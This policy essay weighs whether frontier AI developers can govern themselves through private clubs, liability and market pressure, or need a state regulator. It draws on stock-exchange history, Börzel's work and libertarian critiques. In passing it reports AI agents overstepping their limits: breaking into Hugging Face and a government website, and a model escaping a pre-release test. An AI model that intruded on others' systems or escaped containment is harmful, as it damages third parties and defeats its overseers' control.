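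In 1762, 150 brokers agreed to pay eight pounds a year each to rent Jonathan's coffeehouse for themselves. One of the brokers they ejected sued, and the authorities ruled that the coffeehouse could not exclude outsiders. The brokers then bought their own building in 1773, but anyone could enter for a daily fee, including people they didn't trust. In 1801 they tried a members-only room with fines for misconduct. One member refused to pay his fine, and the venture failed within months. A stricter group raised money for a new exchange, which survived an attempt in 1810 to have Parliament force it open to the public.

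This took about a century, and the brokers could tolerate the mistakes because a default cost somebody money and then trading continued. They also needed the state's permission to exclude people.

Critics object that a club of competitors can use exclusion to keep prices high. Stringham replies that an exchange that overcharges will lose business to rivals, so a harmful rule can't last if rivals are free to enter. That is a fair answer where customers can see what they are paying and go elsewhere, but it fits the later record less well. The New York Stock Exchange took no effective action against market manipulation before the First World War, and Nasdaq's dealers kept their spreads wide for years. Members have a strong reason to punish a broker who cheats other brokers, but less reason to punish a practice that enriches them all at the public's expense.

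### Where the state is weak

The diamond club and the London exchange developed in countries with working courts. In the places Börzel's paradox describes, the state can barely enforce its laws, so the usual threat of government action is missing where people most need private governance. Citizens' groups and local businesses are often too weak there to take the state's place.

Other pressures can sometimes replace the threat. One is the prospect of having no public service at all, which Börzel calls the "shadow of anarchy". Multinational companies in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS because nobody else was doing enough and their businesses depended on it. A foreign government can also hold a company to standards that its host country can't enforce, and consumers can punish a well-known brand. South African mining companies put pressure on one another because one bad operator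 can drag down share prices across the sector.

Börzel and Risse (2021), in *Governance Under Anarchy*, attribute success in such places to fair institutions, leaders people accept as legitimate, and trust among citizens. The political scientist Margaret Levi doubts that trust can truly substitute for the state, since people may trust one another to obey rules only because a state enforces them. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, also suggests that effective and legitimate governance may still need some state authority, even if it comes from elsewhere.

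The paradox applies differently to frontier AI. The United States is a powerful state that has mostly chosen not to regulate, and its main weakness is its limited knowledge of the companies. The European Union can act as an outside authority over American companies that want European customers. But that replaces one government's threat with another's, so it supports Börzel's argument and not the claim that companies need no government.

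### The conditions applied to frontier AI

Private enforcement worked in these cases because the same people dealt with one another repeatedly, could tell when someone had cheated, and could make exclusion a serious penalty. The victims were also mostly members, so they had a reason to complain and somewhere to do it.

Frontier AI partly meets the first condition. A handful of companies lead the field and expect to encounter one another for years. But they mainly compete, whereas diamond dealers need one another's stones and credit. An AI company therefore loses little if its rivals refuse to deal with it. It may also stop caring about their goodwill if it expects to pull far ahead of them.

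Safety breaches by AI developers are hard to detect. An unpaid dealer knows when the money was due, and a stray cow carries its owner's brand, but nobody outside a company may notice if it skips a safety test. Sometimes a company doesn't even know what its own agents have done. Outside evaluators could help if companies gave them enough access. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed this and that OpenAI has promised something similar.

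Exclusion from SAFA would do an AI company little harm at present, because it could keep selling its models without being a member. A company that supplied most of the industry's chips or computing power might be able to impose a heavier penalty by refusing to serve careless developers, much as De Beers dropped disobedient buyers. But it would lose sales and could face an antitrust case.

Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition that the harm should fall on members. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, neither of which had joined a club of AI developers. An accident can hurt other developers indirectly by turning the public against the industry, as the nuclear companies feared after Three Mile Island, but that gives a developer less reason to act than damage to its own property would.

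Like tit-for-tat, the London brokers' blackboard was useful only after somebody had defaulted, so it would come too late for a failure that people could not recover from.

Private ordering is therefore more promising for some AI problems than for others. Companies that share information about attacks on their systems all benefit, deal with one another often, and can stop sharing with any company that shares nothing in return. A promise to delay a profitable model to protect people outside the industry has none of these advantages.

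### Zuckerberg's claim that incentives are already sufficient

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks companies have enough reason to be careful without a common body. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm. He also argued that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that trust will increasingly distinguish one model from another. As an example, he said Meta delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta also says its independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether releases meet them.

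Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly argues that safety is an engineering problem and that market pressure will hold companies to account (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which Axios' *AI+* (2026) described as perhaps the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. But the pause came weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. It shows that an accident can make a company cautious, but not that the company would have been cautious enough beforehand.

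Liability is the strongest of Zuckerberg's incentives, but it depends on the state. A company fears a lawsuit because a court can order it to pay and officials can seize its property if it refuses. Zuckerberg and supporters of a regulator actually disagree over whether the threat of paying for harm afterwards is enough.

Liability may be enough to deter moderate harms, but it isn't enough for very large ones, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could save $1 billion by taking a shortcut that adds a one in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $5 trillion. The shortcut's expected cost to the world is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million, so the company gains by taking it. Liability also deters less when victims can't prove which model hurt them, or when the immediate culprit was a criminal who misused the model.

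Insurers could in theory charge careless developers more, but they would need to know which developers are careless, and rare disasters leave few past claims to learn from. Even in ordinary cases, insurers don't always match prices to risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, on Ellickson's work, notes that one major insurer charged ranchers in Shasta County the same as ranchers elsewhere in California, although their legal risks differed. An insurer can also run out of money after a catastrophe, just as the developer can.

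Customers are good at punishing companies whose products fail them, but less so when a product does what one customer wants at someone else's expense. A person who asks a model to help with a cyberattack, for example, will be happy if it complies. Customers also do not suffer directly when a model escapes from a test before its release. Concern for reputation can discourage a wider range of misconduct, since a company known for recklessness may find it harder to hire researchers who worry about safety, but only if people hear about the conduct.

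### The objection to the threat itself

Even where private incentives fall short, a government threat may not improve matters. Libertarians object that officials can use a threat to extract "voluntary" concessions that no legislature has approved and no court will review.

Suppose an official can issue an order that would cost a company $400 million, and a court would overturn it only after the money was gone. If the company thinks there is a 25 percent chance of the order, it will agree to any demand that costs less than $100 million to avoid the order. That limit is the same whether the official wants better safety tests, a favour for a friend or an end to public criticism. In the economic models of threatened laws, the government uses its leverage for the public's benefit, but officials can use it just as effectively for other purposes.

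This worry is more than theoretical, because OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at the White House's request soon after the suspension of Fable 5. The request may well have been wise, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and the public may never learn what officials said.

In August 2026, the Cato Institute traced a similar problem through the history of American stockbroking. In 1975 Congress let the SEC approve and change more of the industry bodies' rules, and the SEC also used informal pressure to shape what those bodies did. Cato concluded that self-regulation "gradually becomes federal administration by another name".

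But the SEC's supervision was at times too weak, and Cato accepts that Congress had good reason for some of the changes. Its August article is also friendlier to supervised self-regulation than one might expect from a libertarian institute. It proposes several small private bodies, each testing for one kind of danger. A body for cybersecurity would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The bodies would compete to improve their tests beyond a minimum standard set by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Federal agencies would keep the final say over fines, bans and demands for information.

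In October, the Cato Institute welcomed a voluntary commitment between the leading AI companies and the White House. Its terms closely match those of the Accord. Cato liked that companies could choose their own auditors without the government licensing them, and that the Federal Trade Commission might punish broken promises. But the document didn't define the government's own duties. It didn't specify who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether passing an audit protects the company from prosecution, or whether officials could use export controls as they had against Anthropic. Cato concluded that these omissions gave the government wide latitude to punish companies with little justification.

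Large companies can also benefit from this vagueness, because they are present when officials decide what to ask for. Cato points out that smaller and future developers had no say in rules that courts might one day treat as the standard for everyone. Large companies can also weaken the threat through political spending. Platformer (2026) reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

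### Anarchists, classical liberals and pragmatists

Libertarians disagree about how much of this to blame on the state. Anarchists think private parties could supply all the rules a society needs. Stringham's history is useful to them because it suggests that even a complicated market can police itself. The economist Bryan Caplan places Ellickson in a tradition that includes Murray Rothbard and David Friedman, who both thought private firms could replace the state's courts and police.

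Anarchists face the difficulty that a club's rules bind only the people who chose to join it. A hospital whose computers an escaped agent has damaged never agreed to the developers' arbitration, and the developer may never have agreed to the hospital's. An anarchist can reply that a state with power over AI is itself a danger to people who never consented to it. Others share that worry, and Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has warned against concentrating control of advanced AI in a few companies, institutions or governments. This is a good reason to limit what the state can do, but the hospital still needs a way to recover its losses.

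Classical liberals want a state that protects people and property under general rules known in advance. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers is trespassing, so classical liberals can accept both lawsuits and punishment. They object to officials who make up rules as they go. Cato's October article fits this view well, while Cato's August plan goes further by accepting tests before any harm occurs. Some free-market lawyers would rule out a FINRA-like regulator altogether. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), for example, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

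A pragmatist picks the least intrusive option that might work. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), by a conservative who works for an advocacy firm, takes this approach. He would let a private body test models and recommend action, but a federal supervisor would approve its binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. Members would not decide which companies the rules covered. Any compulsory scheme would expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it, which would force its defenders to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel.

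### A published and limited power

Classical liberals and pragmatists can both reply to the objection about informal pressure that a power the law defines and limits will restrain officials better than an undefined one. Anthropic had no published standard to meet when the government suspended Fable 5. A statute could set that standard, the evidence officials need before they act, and how long an order lasts. Cato's August plan would add fixed deadlines for review, a designated court for appeals against exclusion, and a rule on whether a model may stay in use under temporary safeguards during an appeal.

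Fast court review would give officials far less leverage for improper demands than in the earlier calculation. Suppose a court could end an unjustified order so quickly that it cost the company $40 million instead of $400 million. A careful company that put the chance of such an order at 25 percent would then concede no more than $10 million to avoid it. A careless company would still face the full $400 million, because the court would uphold an order against it. Fast review would therefore also give careless companies a stronger reason to become careful.

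The weakness of this reply is that a new statute may only add to the powers officials already have. The SEC's powers were written down, but by Cato's account it used informal pressure anyway. Even with a safety law in place, a president who disliked an AI company could still threaten its exports or its government contracts. To answer the libertarian objection, Congress would also have to bar officials from using export controls or contracts to enforce domestic safety rules, and require them to put their requests to companies in writing. That would be harder than creating a regulator, since the president would have to sign a bill giving up a power he has already used.
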